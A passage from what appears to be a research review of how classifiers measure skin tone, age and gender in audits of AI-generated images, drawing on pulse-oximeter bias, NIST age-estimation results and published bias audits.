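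At the same arterial saturation, all five devices read higher for patients with dark skin (an ITA of −44°) than for those with light skin (46°), by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points depending on the device. The consequences were much larger near the health service's threshold for seeking help, a reading of 94 percent or lower. Among patients whose arterial saturation was 92 percent or lower, the devices read above 94 percent for 1.2 to 26.9 percent of those with light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent of those with dark skin. False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin.

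Those ranges also reflect differences between devices. The worst oximeter missed low oxygen in light-skinned patients more often than the best one did in dark-skinned patients.

Regulators usually judge oximeters by their root mean square error, which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. In EXAKT, this figure showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. A simplified example shows why. Suppose two patients both have an arterial saturation of 92 percent, and the readings for each scatter around an average with a standard deviation of 2 points:

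| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Average error | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Root mean square error | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Readings above 94% | 7% | 23% |

The device has a slightly smaller overall error for the patient with darker skin but misses that patient's low oxygen more than three times as often.

EXAKT is a limited guide to home use because its patients were critically ill, and poor blood flow may have increased the bias. Martin and colleagues also cite two earlier clinical studies of about 400 patients each that disagreed about whether skin tone affected accuracy. Both measured skin tone subjectively.

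Laboratory tests on healthy volunteers avoid the complications of illness. Researchers lower the oxygen in the air that volunteers breathe, then compare the oximeter's readings with arterial blood measurements at several saturation levels. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, tested 34 volunteers this way and found that nine of 11 devices did worse in the darkest group than in the lightest. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 devices, and 11 of them read higher, relative to arterial blood, for people with dark skin. The bias is common but not universal, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

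### The regulator's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews oximeters before manufacturers can sell them for medical use. Under its 2013 guidance, manufacturers test at least ten people, and at least two, or 15 percent, must be "darkly pigmented". Leeb and colleagues point out that the guidance does not define the term. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, suggest that too little diversity of skin pigment during development may be one reason some oximeters perform worse on darker skin.

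In January 2025 the agency proposed a much more demanding test. The main recommendations in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) are:

| Item | Draft recommendation |
|---|---|
| Participants | At least 150 healthy adults |
| Measurements | At least 3,000 pairs, at arterial saturations from 70 to 100% |
| Skin tone groups | At least 25% of participants in each of Monk steps 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 |
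| Instrument check | At least half of the 8–10 group with an ITA of −50° or lower at the forehead |
| Overall accuracy | Root mean square error below 3 points |
| Difference in average error, saturation above 85% | Below 1.5 points |
| Difference in average error, saturation 70–85% | Below 3.5 points |

The last two limits apply both to the largest difference between any two Monk groups and to a 100-degree change in ITA. Staff judge the Monk step by looking at the forehead, and measure ITA both there and where the sensor's light enters the skin.

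The instrument check prevents manufacturers from filling the darkest group with borderline cases. On the published Monk colours, step 8 has an ITA of about −55°, but someone halfway between steps 7 and 8 would have an ITA of about −38°. Without the check, a manufacturer could recruit mostly such people and still meet the quota for steps 8 to 10.

Manufacturers would have to show with statistical significance that a device meets each limit. A device can therefore fail because its error is too large or because too few people took part to rule out a large error. This may partly explain why, in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, 22 of the 34 oximeters met the 2013 accuracy limit with 24 participants per device, but only one met the criteria that the researchers expected from the FDA. More devices passed when the groups of participants were larger, and 18 could pass or fail depending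 on which participants the researchers included.

Martin and colleagues think the proposed limits may be too loose. A difference of 1.5 points was at the upper end of what they found in EXAKT, where it was accompanied by large differences in missed cases. Scaled to 100 degrees of ITA, the differences in their study ran from about 0.7 to 1.7 points, so the worst of the five devices would narrowly fail and others could pass. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that other commenters asked the agency to justify the larger sample and to align its guidance with a forthcoming international standard.

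The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version would not be legally binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". For fiscal 2027 the agency moved it up to its second tier of priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) describes this tier as documents the agency will publish if resources permit.

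### Visual scales against instruments

The draft describes the Monk scale as having high inter-rater reliability and cites Schumann and colleagues, whose raters labelled photographs for research on AI fairness, whereas staff in an oximeter trial judge a person in front of them. Weir and colleagues tested in-person rating in a dermatology clinic. Two raters who independently assigned Monk steps had a weighted kappa of 0.75 across all body sites, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.45 for pigment on the Pantone SkinTone Guide. Repeated ITA measurements were more consistent, at 0.98 on a related measure with the same maximum.

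Two ways of measuring skin tone can each give consistent results and still disagree. Leeb and colleagues' staff, estimating Fitzpatrick types by eye, often classified volunteers as darkly pigmented when the spectrophotometer did not. Under the 2013 guidance, a manufacturer could therefore meet its quota of "darkly pigmented" people without testing anyone with very dark skin. Leeb and colleagues recommend that oximeter studies stop using these visual estimates.

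*Utility of skin tone on pulse oximetry in critically ill patients* compared six methods of measuring skin tone in 128 patients and found that their results differed. The Monk scale had the closest relationship with oximeter error. On that scale, readings for patients with dark skin were 2.4 points higher, relative to arterial blood, than readings for patients with lighter skin. The interval was wide, from 0.5 to 4.3 points, and the p-value of 0.01 would not pass a strict correction for the eight skin tone measurements the researchers compared. The study is therefore weak evidence that a visual scale predicts oximeter error better than an instrument.

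An instrument reading also depends on where on the body staff take it. The median ITA of Leeb and colleagues' volunteers was 19.5° on the forehead, 23.4° on the back of the finger and 32.2° on the inner upper arm. The first two values fall in the "tan" class and the third in the "intermediate" class. For an oximeter, the most relevant site is presumably the skin that the light passes through. Martin and colleagues note that nobody has established which site is best and that there is no gold standard for measuring skin tone.

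### What carries over to generated faces

Some sources explicitly connect medicine and AI. The FDA supports its choice of the Monk scale with two papers on AI fairness, and an article in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes how the scale came to be used in oximeter testing. The article overstates the results of the 34-device study by saying it proved the devices faulty. Most of them met the existing accuracy limit, and only 11 read higher for darker skin. *Going beyond the means* extends the oximeter problem to other medical devices that use light. The following comparison with audits of generated images is an inference from the medical findings.

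An acceptable average error can hide a serious error for one group, both in EXAKT's oximeters and in the gender detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested. Errors also matter most near a threshold. An oximeter that reads 1.5 percentage points too high will rarely mislead a doctor about a patient at 99 percent, but it can change the decision for a patient at 92 percent. Suppose skin tone software rates every face one Monk step too dark, and an auditor counts steps 7 to 10 as darker skin. If 2 of a prompt's 100 faces belong at step 6, the error adds 2 percentage points to the share counted as darker, and if 40 belong there, it adds 40. The average error is one step in both cases, so an auditor also needs to know how many faces are next to the cutoff.

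Balestri's results showed that race is a poor proxy for pigment in generated images too. An auditor making a claim about skin tone has to measure it and validate the measurement. Medical researchers measure ITA with a spectrophotometer, which rests on the skin and supplies its own light, so their confidence in ITA does not extend to values computed from a picture.

Two rules in the FDA's draft would also improve tests of auditing classifiers. The first is that manufacturers may not test a device on the people whose readings they used to calibrate it. Lyu and colleagues designed their combined gender detector after studying errors on the same 6,000 pictures they used to score it. The second asks manufacturers to keep every enrolled participant in the analysis, even when a reading is missing or invalid, and to report how many pairs of readings are incomplete. Auditors who drop pictures without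 a clear face could likewise report how many they dropped.

An arterial blood sample measures a patient's oxygen without relying on anyone's impression of the patient, so it can expose an error that every oximeter shares. An audit of generated images has no equivalent measurement. If all viewers judge faces that look Black as darker than their pixels suggest, an auditor can compare those judgements with the pixels but cannot tell which reflects the real skin tone.

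## Age classifiers and the under-18 filter

A birth date is a firm reference for a real person's age, but a generated person has no birth date. An auditor who reports that an image generator draws few old people is therefore describing how old the people look.

### Birth date, appearance and prompt

Chronological age is the time since a person's birth. Apparent age is how old viewers judge the person to be, usually measured by averaging several guesses. A prompt can also request an age, as in "a 70-year-old doctor" or "a teenager".

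A generated person always has an apparent age, which is the only possible reference label when the prompt doesn't mention an age. Even when the prompt requests an age, the generator may not follow it.

Developers train and test most age software to estimate actual age, using photographs of people whose birth dates they know. That suits a shop that sells alcohol, but an audit of how generators depict people needs apparent age. If a man of 40 looks 33 to almost everyone, the audit should count him as 33.

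### Mean absolute error and the pull toward the middle

Developers usually report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and the true age:

mean absolute error = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) / n

Suppose three people are 20, 33 and 60 years old, and software estimates their ages as 24, 31 and 52. The errors are 4, 2 and 8 years, so the mean absolute error is 4.7 years. This measure ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low. Software that overestimates every age by five years has the same mean absolute error as software that overestimates half the ages by five years and underestimates the rest by five, but only the first changes the average age in an audit.

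Other classifiers, including FairFace, sort faces into age groups. A two-year underestimate still puts a person of 30 in an adult group, but it moves a person of 21 into the 10–19 group.

Age models also tend to pull the young and the old toward the middle. If a face would suit a person of 60 as well as one of 80, and the training photographs contain many more people of 60, an estimate nearer 60 gives the smaller average error. In a simple model with normally distributed ages and errors, the average estimate for people of age a is:

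m + w × (a − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average age in the training photographs, s is the standard deviation of those ages, and e is the standard deviation of the error in what a face reveals about age. With m = 35, s = 15 and e = 7.5, w is 0.8. The software then estimates an average age of 63 for people who are 70 and 15 for children who are 10. An auditor who used it to count people over 65 would miss most of those younger than about 72, and one who used it to count under-18s would miss most of those older than about 14.

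### NIST's age evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an open evaluation of age estimation software. In its 2014 study, the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on visa photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the best error on the same photographs has fallen to 3.1 years. Their August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms and about eleven million photographs of real people from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests.

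The algorithms' errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photographs. Errors also varied with the type of picture. An algorithm from Brno University of Technology was off by 2.8 years on mugshots but 10.5 on visa photographs. One from the British company Yoti was off by 2.4 years on mugshots and 4.3 on webcam pictures from the border.

Shops and websites mainly need to know whether someone is above a legal age. Because estimates are uncertain, when the age limit is 18 they often set the software's threshold at 25 and ask anyone it places below that for other proof of age. A false positive is a minor whom the software places at 25 or older. The table gives the share of people of each age that five of the algorithms placed at 25 or older, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

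| Algorithm | Mean absolute error, ages 18–24 | Age 14 | Age 17 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 0.1% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Yoti, third version | 3.3 years | 1.0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| ROC, first version | 3.5 years | 2.0% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Neurotechnology, first version | 3.7 years | 20.0% | 35.3% | 46.5% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 years | 24.6% | 52.2% | 71.7% |

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean absolute error is unsuitable for judging age checks because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. The ROC and Neurotechnology algorithms have almost the same mean absolute error, but the Neurotechnology algorithm judged ten times as many 14-year-olds to be 25 or older.

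Sex and region of birth also affect the results. Errors are generally larger for women. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls than for boys. Yoti's third version classified 5.6 percent of the girls and 0.8 percent of the boys as 25 or older. Neurotechnology's first version classified 84 percent of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa as 25 or older, compared with 6 percent of those born in Eastern Europe. Its second version reduced the rate for boys born in West Africa to 10 percent, but the rate for boys born in East Asia stayed at about 37 percent.

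These results don't show that the algorithms always pull estimates toward the middle. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues also tested the software on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took at ages from 20 to 43. The algorithms usually overestimated his age, often by about five years across the whole period, rather than pulling their estimates toward one age. Their estimates also varied by an average of one to three years from one picture to the next.

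Newer software is more accurate and has smaller demographic gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the May 2026 results, the lowest false positive rate at a threshold of 25 was 1.7 percent. There is still no single best algorithm, because the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

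### How much carries over to generated faces?

NIST's error rates are a poor guide to any particular audit. The test photographs show real people, mostly facing a camera in an office, whereas a generated face may be small, stylised or half in shadow. NIST also measures error against recorded ages, which doesn't show how closely the software's estimates match viewers' impressions of age. The 33 algorithms tested don't include DeepFace or FairFace.

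If sex, glasses and image quality change the estimates for real people, they probably do so for generated ones too, and images from different generators differ in all three. The Kalina test points to another risk. Errors that vary from person to person partly cancel in a large sample, but if a generator keeps drawing nearly the same face, the classifier may make nearly the same error each time.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested FairFace's age classifier on generated faces. They asked eight generators for people of specified gender, race and age, and compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. The prompts described five age groups as "girl" or "boy", "teenager", "young", "middle-aged" and "old". FairFace's errors were all between neighbouring groups, and it recognised the group aged 60 and over comparatively well. On three sets of real photographs,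 it chose the right age group 73 percent of the time on average.

FairFace was least reliable at the age boundary nearest to legal adulthood. The generators often drew similar faces for "teenager" and "young", and Wei and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the pictures, not to FairFace. That is plausible, but it can't be established from the prompt alone. If a "teenager" looks 25, the 20–39 group is the correct label, and only viewers' judgements of age could separate such cases from real mistakes.

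Wei and colleagues add that the age errors tend to average out in the totals. This is more likely in their test set, which had equal numbers in each group, than in an audit. FairFace labeled more than 80 percent of the faces from six of the eight generators as aged 20 to 39. If 1,000 faces included 850 people in that group and 50 teenagers, and FairFace mislabeled 10 percent of each group as the other, it would label 130 people as teenagers, because it would add 85 young adults and lose only 5 teenagers. Such errors lower the count of young adults, so the finding that generators mostly draw young adults would still hold, but the count of teenagers would be more than double the true number.

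The audit's main question was whether words such as "sad" or "fearful" change who appears. A classifier might mistake a frowning person for an older one, so Wei and colleagues repeated their test with 4,000 faces for each of six emotions. FairFace sometimes labelled middle-aged people as old but hardly ever confused the young with the middle-aged. The rise in middle-aged faces under negative emotions is therefore unlikely to come from the classifier.

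### The missing children and old people in Balestri's audit

Balestri used DeepFace to estimate ages in the 3,200 pictures from neutral prompts. The average estimate was 26.5 years for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5. Balestri concludes that the default person is between 20 and 35, and that children and old people hardly appear.

DeepFace's documentation reports a mean absolute error of 4.65 years for its age model. The model assigns a probability to every whole age from 0 to 100 and returns the average, weighted by those probabilities. It can return almost any age, but it returns one near 0 or 100 only when nearly all the probability is on ages near that end. If it gives a face a 60 percent chance of being 8 and a 40 percent chance of being 25, it returns about 15.

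Balestri's published figures allow a rough check on how much this pull could hide. The test statistic for the gap between the generators (t = 42.35, with 1,600 pictures each) implies that the age estimates for each generator had a standard deviation of only about 3.5 years. Independent errors averaging 4.65 years would produce a standard deviation of almost 6 years even if everyone pictured looked the same age. DeepFace must therefore have made smaller errors on these pictures, made similar errors on many of them, or compressed real differences in age.

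The small spread limits how many old people DeepFace could have mistaken for younger ones. If a share q of the people receives estimates that differ by d years from everyone else's, that difference alone adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance. For a share of 5 percent, the spread would exceed 3.5 years if d were more than about 16 years. So if 5 percent of each generator's people looked 70, DeepFace must have placed them in their forties on average, an error of more than 20 years. That is unlikely for a tool with an average error under five years. The near absence of old people is probably real, although this check could miss a share of 1 percent.

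DeepFace could estimate 16-year-olds at 22, an error not much larger than its average, and they would not stand out among the other people in Gemini's images. It could also miss younger children, but only by making larger errors. If 5 percent of the people looked 8 and DeepFace estimated them at 20, the spread of estimated ages could still be 3.5 years. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the generators draw no teenagers, and only moderate evidence that they draw no younger children. Looking through the images could settle both questions.

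The 5.2-year gap between the generators is also hard to separate from gender. GPT's average age falls almost linearly as its share of women rises, from 33.7 years for "a human being" (0.8 percent women) to 29.0 for "someone" (72.5 percent). Extending that line to Gemini's 93.7 percent women gives 27.6 years, close to Gemini's actual average. GPT may draw women younger than men, or DeepFace may underestimate women's ages. However, Gemini's prompts show the opposite pattern, with the highest average ages, 28.1 and 28.5, in the two prompts with about 99 percent women. An auditor could test DeepFace by comparing its estimates with viewers' guesses for women and men separately.

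### OpenAI's filter for uploaded pictures

An age threshold can serve protection or counting, and the best setting differs. These are Hanaoka and colleagues' results for Regula's algorithm with a legal limit of 18:

| Threshold | Minors who pass | Adults asked for other proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The figures for minors give most weight to 17-year-olds, who the researchers assume are most likely to try, while those for adults weight all ages from 18 to 71 equally. A shop may well accept the 12.6 percent, but an auditor who counted everyone below 25 as a minor would report 12.6 percent minors in a set of pictures that showed none.

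A filter at OpenAI has a similar bias by design. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that checks the pictures users upload for editing. When OpenAI launched the image generator, it did not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children. The classifier gives each picture one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. OpenAI tested it on almost 4,000 pictures:

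| Category | Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Either | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |

The classifier recognised 97 percent of the pictures of children. This is its recall for that class, which is the same as class accuracy. Precision is the share of pictures with a given label that are labelled correctly, and a fifth of the "child" labels were wrong. Recall for adults is low because OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child". Pictures that show both an adult and a child are also labelled "child". OpenAI doesn't say whether the reference labels came from known ages or from people's impressions.

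The classifier missed 22.4 percent of the adult pictures, or about 206. Recall for people of any age was 99 percent, so only about 20 pictures of people received the "no photorealistic person" label. Even if all of these showed adults, about 186 adult pictures, or about 20 percent, must have received the "child" label.

OpenAI uses the classifier as a filter, but suppose an auditor used it to count children in 1,000 generated pictures, each showing one photorealistic person, with children in 5 percent of them. It would label up to:

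- 50 × 0.97 = 48.5 pictures of children as "child"
- 950 × 0.224 = 212.8 pictures of adults as "child"

The auditor would report that about 26 percent of the people were children, five times the true share. Even at the lower error rate of 20 percent for adults, the figure would be 24 percent. Precision would fall from 80 percent to 19 percent, because children made up more than half of the people in OpenAI's test but only 5 percent of those in the audit.

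The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the true 5 percent if the auditor knew the exact error rates. But if the auditor used the lower rate in the formula when the higher one applied to the generated pictures, the corrected share would be 7.7 percent. The larger problem is that the classifier mainly misclassifies adults who look young, and generators draw many of them. Suppose two generators draw only adults, and the classifier labels 30 percent of those in their twenties and 10 percent of the older ones as children. A generator that draws 80 percent of its people in their twenties would appear to draw 26 percent children, and one that draws 30 percent in their twenties would appear to draw 16 percent.

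A classifier tuned to protect children is therefore poor at counting them. Suppose another classifier, tuned to count them, misses 10 of the 50 children and labels 10 of the 950 adults as children. The errors cancel, so its estimate is exactly 5 percent, which is ideal for an audit. But it would be a poor filter, letting through a fifth of the pictures of children, compared with 3 percent for OpenAI's.

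The same model could do both jobs if it returned a score instead of a fixed label. A developer would set a cautious threshold for the filter, and an auditor would set a separate threshold for each generator, using viewers' judgements of a random sample of its pictures.

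## How published audits check their own classifiers

Most audits of generated images check their classifier in some way, though often briefly. Auditors label a sample by hand, argue that their finding is too large to be an error, run the classifier on pictures whose prompts named the group, compare several classifiers with one another, or test the classifier on photographs that already have labels. Only hand-labelling compares the classifier's output with what a viewer perceives in the audited pictures.

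### Hand-checking a sample

Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion and 100 from GPT-image-1. One of them labelled a random 50 of these by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, or 96 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 87 to 99 percent, so about 1 to 13 percent of all the labels could be wrong.

The main finding holds even at the highest error rate in that range. DeepFace labelled 76.4 percent of the people in the Stable Diffusion pictures as men. If 13 percent of the labels were wrong, and every error was a woman labelled as a man, the true share of men would still be about 63 percent.

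The smaller findings are less reliable. Gupta and Brown report that 57.6 percent of the pictures for occupations historically held by women showed men. If 7.6 percent of the pictures for these occupations showed women mislabeled as men, the true split would be even, and an error rate of that size is well within the interval. They also report four percentage points more men for SDXL than for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the hand check included only about 12 pictures from each version. Even if all 12 labels were correct, that would not rule out an error rate of about 20 percent for that version.

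Gupta and Brown acknowledge that their sample is small and that they cannot measure reliability with a single reviewer. They also report detecting faces in all 8,100 pictures, but this means little because they had turned off DeepFace's requirement that it find a face. Lyu and colleagues, using different prompts, found that people could not judge gender in an average of 12.48 percent of the pictures from SDXL and two other generators.

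### The argument from size

Gupta and Brown's second defence is that only a classifier error "of an implausible magnitude" could explain 76.4 percent men. Their paper does not calculate how large the error would have to be. If a generator draws equal numbers of men and women, then:

share labelled men = 50% + (accuracy on men − accuracy on women) / 2

The classifier would have to be 53 percentage points more accurate on men than on women to label 76.4 percent of the images as men when the true share is 50 percent. Of the seven detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested, only CLIP-Uncertain has a gap that large, at 59 points. The next largest gap is 21 points. They did not test DeepFace.

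In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested gender classification on faces generated with prompts such as "Front photo of a Black woman". They cropped the pictures to the face and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt. The table shows their results beside some of Lyu and colleagues'. The last column shows what each classifier would report for a generator that produces equal numbers of men and women.

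| Classifier and pictures | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Reported share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Uncertain, Lyu and colleagues | 96.5% | 37.4% | 80% |
| DeepFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.6% | 51.1% | 74% |
| DeepFace, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 100.0% | 76.5% | 62% |
| Face++, Lyu and colleagues | 98.1% | 77.1% | 61% |
| FairFace, Lyu and colleagues | 98.7% | 88.3% | 55% |
| FairFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9% | 96.8% | 51% |

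The classifier that Gupta and Brown chose therefore comes close to the error they thought implausible, on a generator almost identical to one they audited. Correcting for these accuracies would lower their estimate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 77.3 percent men to 56 percent.

That correction is probably too strong. A third of the women in Doh and colleagues' test were Black, and DeepFace recognised only 32.5 percent of them as women. It recognised about 60 percent of the Asian and White women, which would still produce 70 percent men from an even split. DeepFace also probably didn't miss half of the women from all four versions, because the reviewer should then have found about 11 errors in the 50 pictures checked by hand, not two. But at the accuracies in Doh and colleagues' test, DeepFace would make only two or three errors in the roughly dozen pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the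 hand check cannot rule out a failure confined to that version.

A failure of that kind would distort comparisons between versions. If 70 percent of the people generated by both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium were men, DeepFace would report 84 percent for the first and 77 percent for the second. Gupta and Brown report a fall of about the same size, from 77.3 to 70.1 percent, between version 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That fall may reflect an improvement in the generator, or DeepFace may classify the newer images more accurately.

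Wei and colleagues also argue from the size of the effect in their audit of 56,000 faces, and they have better evidence. They report that prompts for a sad, fearful, angry or disgusted person produce more men than a prompt that names no emotion. The smallest increase is for fear, where the share of men rises from about 58 to 73 percent, averaged over eight generators. FairFace's errors could explain that increase alone only if it labelled 37 percent of women as men when they looked afraid and almost none otherwise. In Wei and colleagues' test on faces showing each emotion, FairFace correctly identified at least 97 percent of each gender for every emotion. An error rate of 3 percent could add only about one percentage point to the share of men.

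The choice of classifier mattered a great deal here. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 68.7 percent of "happy" women as women but 11.3 percent of "unhappy" ones. FairFace recognised 91.3 percent of the same unhappy women. If a generator drew 42 percent women for both emotions, an auditor using DeepFace would report about 29 percent women among happy people and 5 percent among unhappy people. This false effect is larger than the real one Wei and colleagues measured for fear.

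Wei and colleagues also use the direction of their software's errors to defend a result, but less convincingly. They found that fear, anger and disgust raised the share of faces that the software rated as unattractive, and did so more for women than for men. The software makes more mistakes on women, but Wei and colleagues argue that it mostly rates them too high. In a test on photographs, it rated 56 of 257 women of medium attractiveness too high and 35 too low. However, it rated 14 percent of the medium women too low, compared with 9 percent of the medium men (27 of 304), so its errors could add to the gap between women and men.

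### Prompts that name the group

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* proposes a way to change the apparent race and gender of each person in a group picture. The researchers use FairFace's labels to measure how well the method works, so they first tested FairFace, along with CLIP and DeepFace. They asked two generators for pictures of two to four people of the same race and gender. They kept only the pictures in which a face detector found the requested number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

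| Classifier | Race correct | Race label outside the test's categories | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

These figures show that FairFace and CLIP can classify race and gender when the prompt specifies them. Faces from neutral prompts are probably harder to classify. A prompt for "women" may produce long hair, makeup or other features associated with the word, while a prompt for "a mechanic" may produce a cap, safety glasses and a side view. The face count removes many pictures with hidden faces. FairFace recognised only 88.3 percent of the women in images from Lyu and colleagues' neutral prompts, but they also used other generators, so the prompts may account for only part of the difference.

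The test's racial categories also make it easier. They include White, Black, Asian and Indian people but leave out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom classifiers often confuse with other groups. Wei and colleagues found similar confusion among 19 human raters, who correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89 to 97 percent of the time but often mistook Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces for one another. Neutral prompts can produce faces from any of these groups, and the classifier must assign each face to a category.

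A test with known prompts also assumes that the generated images match the prompts. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) checked this for an early face generator that took race and gender as settings. Five people labelled each of 400 faces, and the majority disagreed with the requested gender on seven, or 1.75 percent. Doh and colleagues report no such check, but generator errors can hardly explain DeepFace's results, because FairFace labelled 96.8 percent of the same women as women.

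DeepFace's accuracy on one generator's images is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. It labelled 92.7 percent of faces correctly in the group pictures, which came from FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but only about 75 percent of the plain faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1. An earlier study, *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), compared DeepFace with human labels and found a middling average F1 score of 0.81 for gender, where 1 is perfect.

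The steering method pushes each face toward what the generator draws when a prompt names a group, so the steered faces should resemble those in the accuracy test. The unsteered baseline faces come from neutral prompts. FairFace may therefore be more accurate after steering than before it, and part of the measured change could come from that difference in accuracy.

### Agreement between classifiers

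The same researchers measured agreement among FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender. They call this an independent check on the accuracy figures. The alpha for gender looks slightly too high. DeepFace got gender wrong on 7.3 percent of faces and the other two on almost none, so if all three labelled the same faces, alpha could be at most about 0.90.

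Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because classifiers can make the same mistakes. Suppose three developers each train a classifier on photographs in which nearly all the women have long hair. A generator then produces images of 60 men and 40 women, and ten of the women have short hair. All three classifiers label those ten as men and the rest correctly. Their agreement is perfect, with an alpha of 1, but the measured share of women is 30 percent instead of 40. This can happen even if the developers used different photographs, because different collections from the web can have the same gaps, and annotators with the same habits can label them in the same way.

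Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of faces if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agreed on 98 percent, most of their mistakes would have to fall on the same faces, so high agreement between mediocre classifiers is a warning sign of shared mistakes.

Doh and colleagues found that three classifiers erred in the same direction. FairFace, DeepFace and InsightFace were all less accurate on women than on men for plain faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and all were less accurate on "unhappy" women than on "happy" ones. Averaging their labels would still overcount men.

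Disagreement between classifiers is more useful than agreement, since at least one of two conflicting labels must be wrong. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced equal numbers of men and women, FairFace would label 51 percent of them as men and DeepFace would label 74 percent as men, at the accuracies Doh and colleagues measured. Gupta and Brown could have discovered such a problem with little extra work by running FairFace on their 8,000 pictures. They would then have needed hand labels to find out which classifier was wrong.

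### Vision-language models tested on photographs

Some recent auditors replace the face classifier with a general vision-language model, which can follow written instructions, consider the whole picture and answer that it cannot tell. Maurya and colleagues used one to measure skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale. They first tested three such models on MST-E, a set of photographs of 19 people with reference labels approved by Monk. They gave each model a picture of the scale and a photograph, asked for a number from 1 to 10, and ran the whole set three times.

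Sixty volunteers recruited through posters at a Munich university also rated 108 photographs each. In the table's third column, a rating is correct if it fell in the right group of steps (1–3, 4–6 or 7–10). Kappa measures agreement on those groups beyond chance.

| Rater | Average error | Correct group | Kappa | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 steps | 81% | 0.71 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 steps | 79% | 0.69 | 27% |
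| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 steps | 71% | 0.57 | 19% |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 steps | 72% | 0.60 | 37% |
| All volunteers | 1.46 steps | 59% | 0.34 | 26% |

Maurya and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini as their auditor because it beat even the best volunteer on every measure except exact matches. However, the volunteers had no training, and the table reports their scores individually. Combined labels from trained annotators would be a more demanding comparison. The models also rated about 1,500 photographs of only 19 people, so a model that misjudged two or three people could still score well. GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the photographs, and the test left those out.

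The audit covered 2,515 portraits from three generators, which were prompted for people in 210 occupations "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". GPT-5 mini rated the low-income portraits darker than the high-income ones by 1.5 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 1.6 for GPT-5 Image-mini and 0.8 for Grok 2 Image.

An average error of 0.93 steps does not undermine these gaps if it is the same for portraits of rich and poor people. The MST-E photographs cannot be used to check this because nobody in them posed as rich or poor, whereas a generated low-income portrait may have worn clothes and duller light. If GPT-5 mini associates poverty with darker skin, it could rate the same face darker in such a picture, which would produce the effect the audit was meant to detect. Asking for a plain background and no makeup reduced the gap only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.5 steps for GPT-5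 Image-mini. This is some evidence against that explanation, although the pictures still included clothing. An auditor could settle the question by pasting one face onto both kinds of portrait and comparing the ratings.

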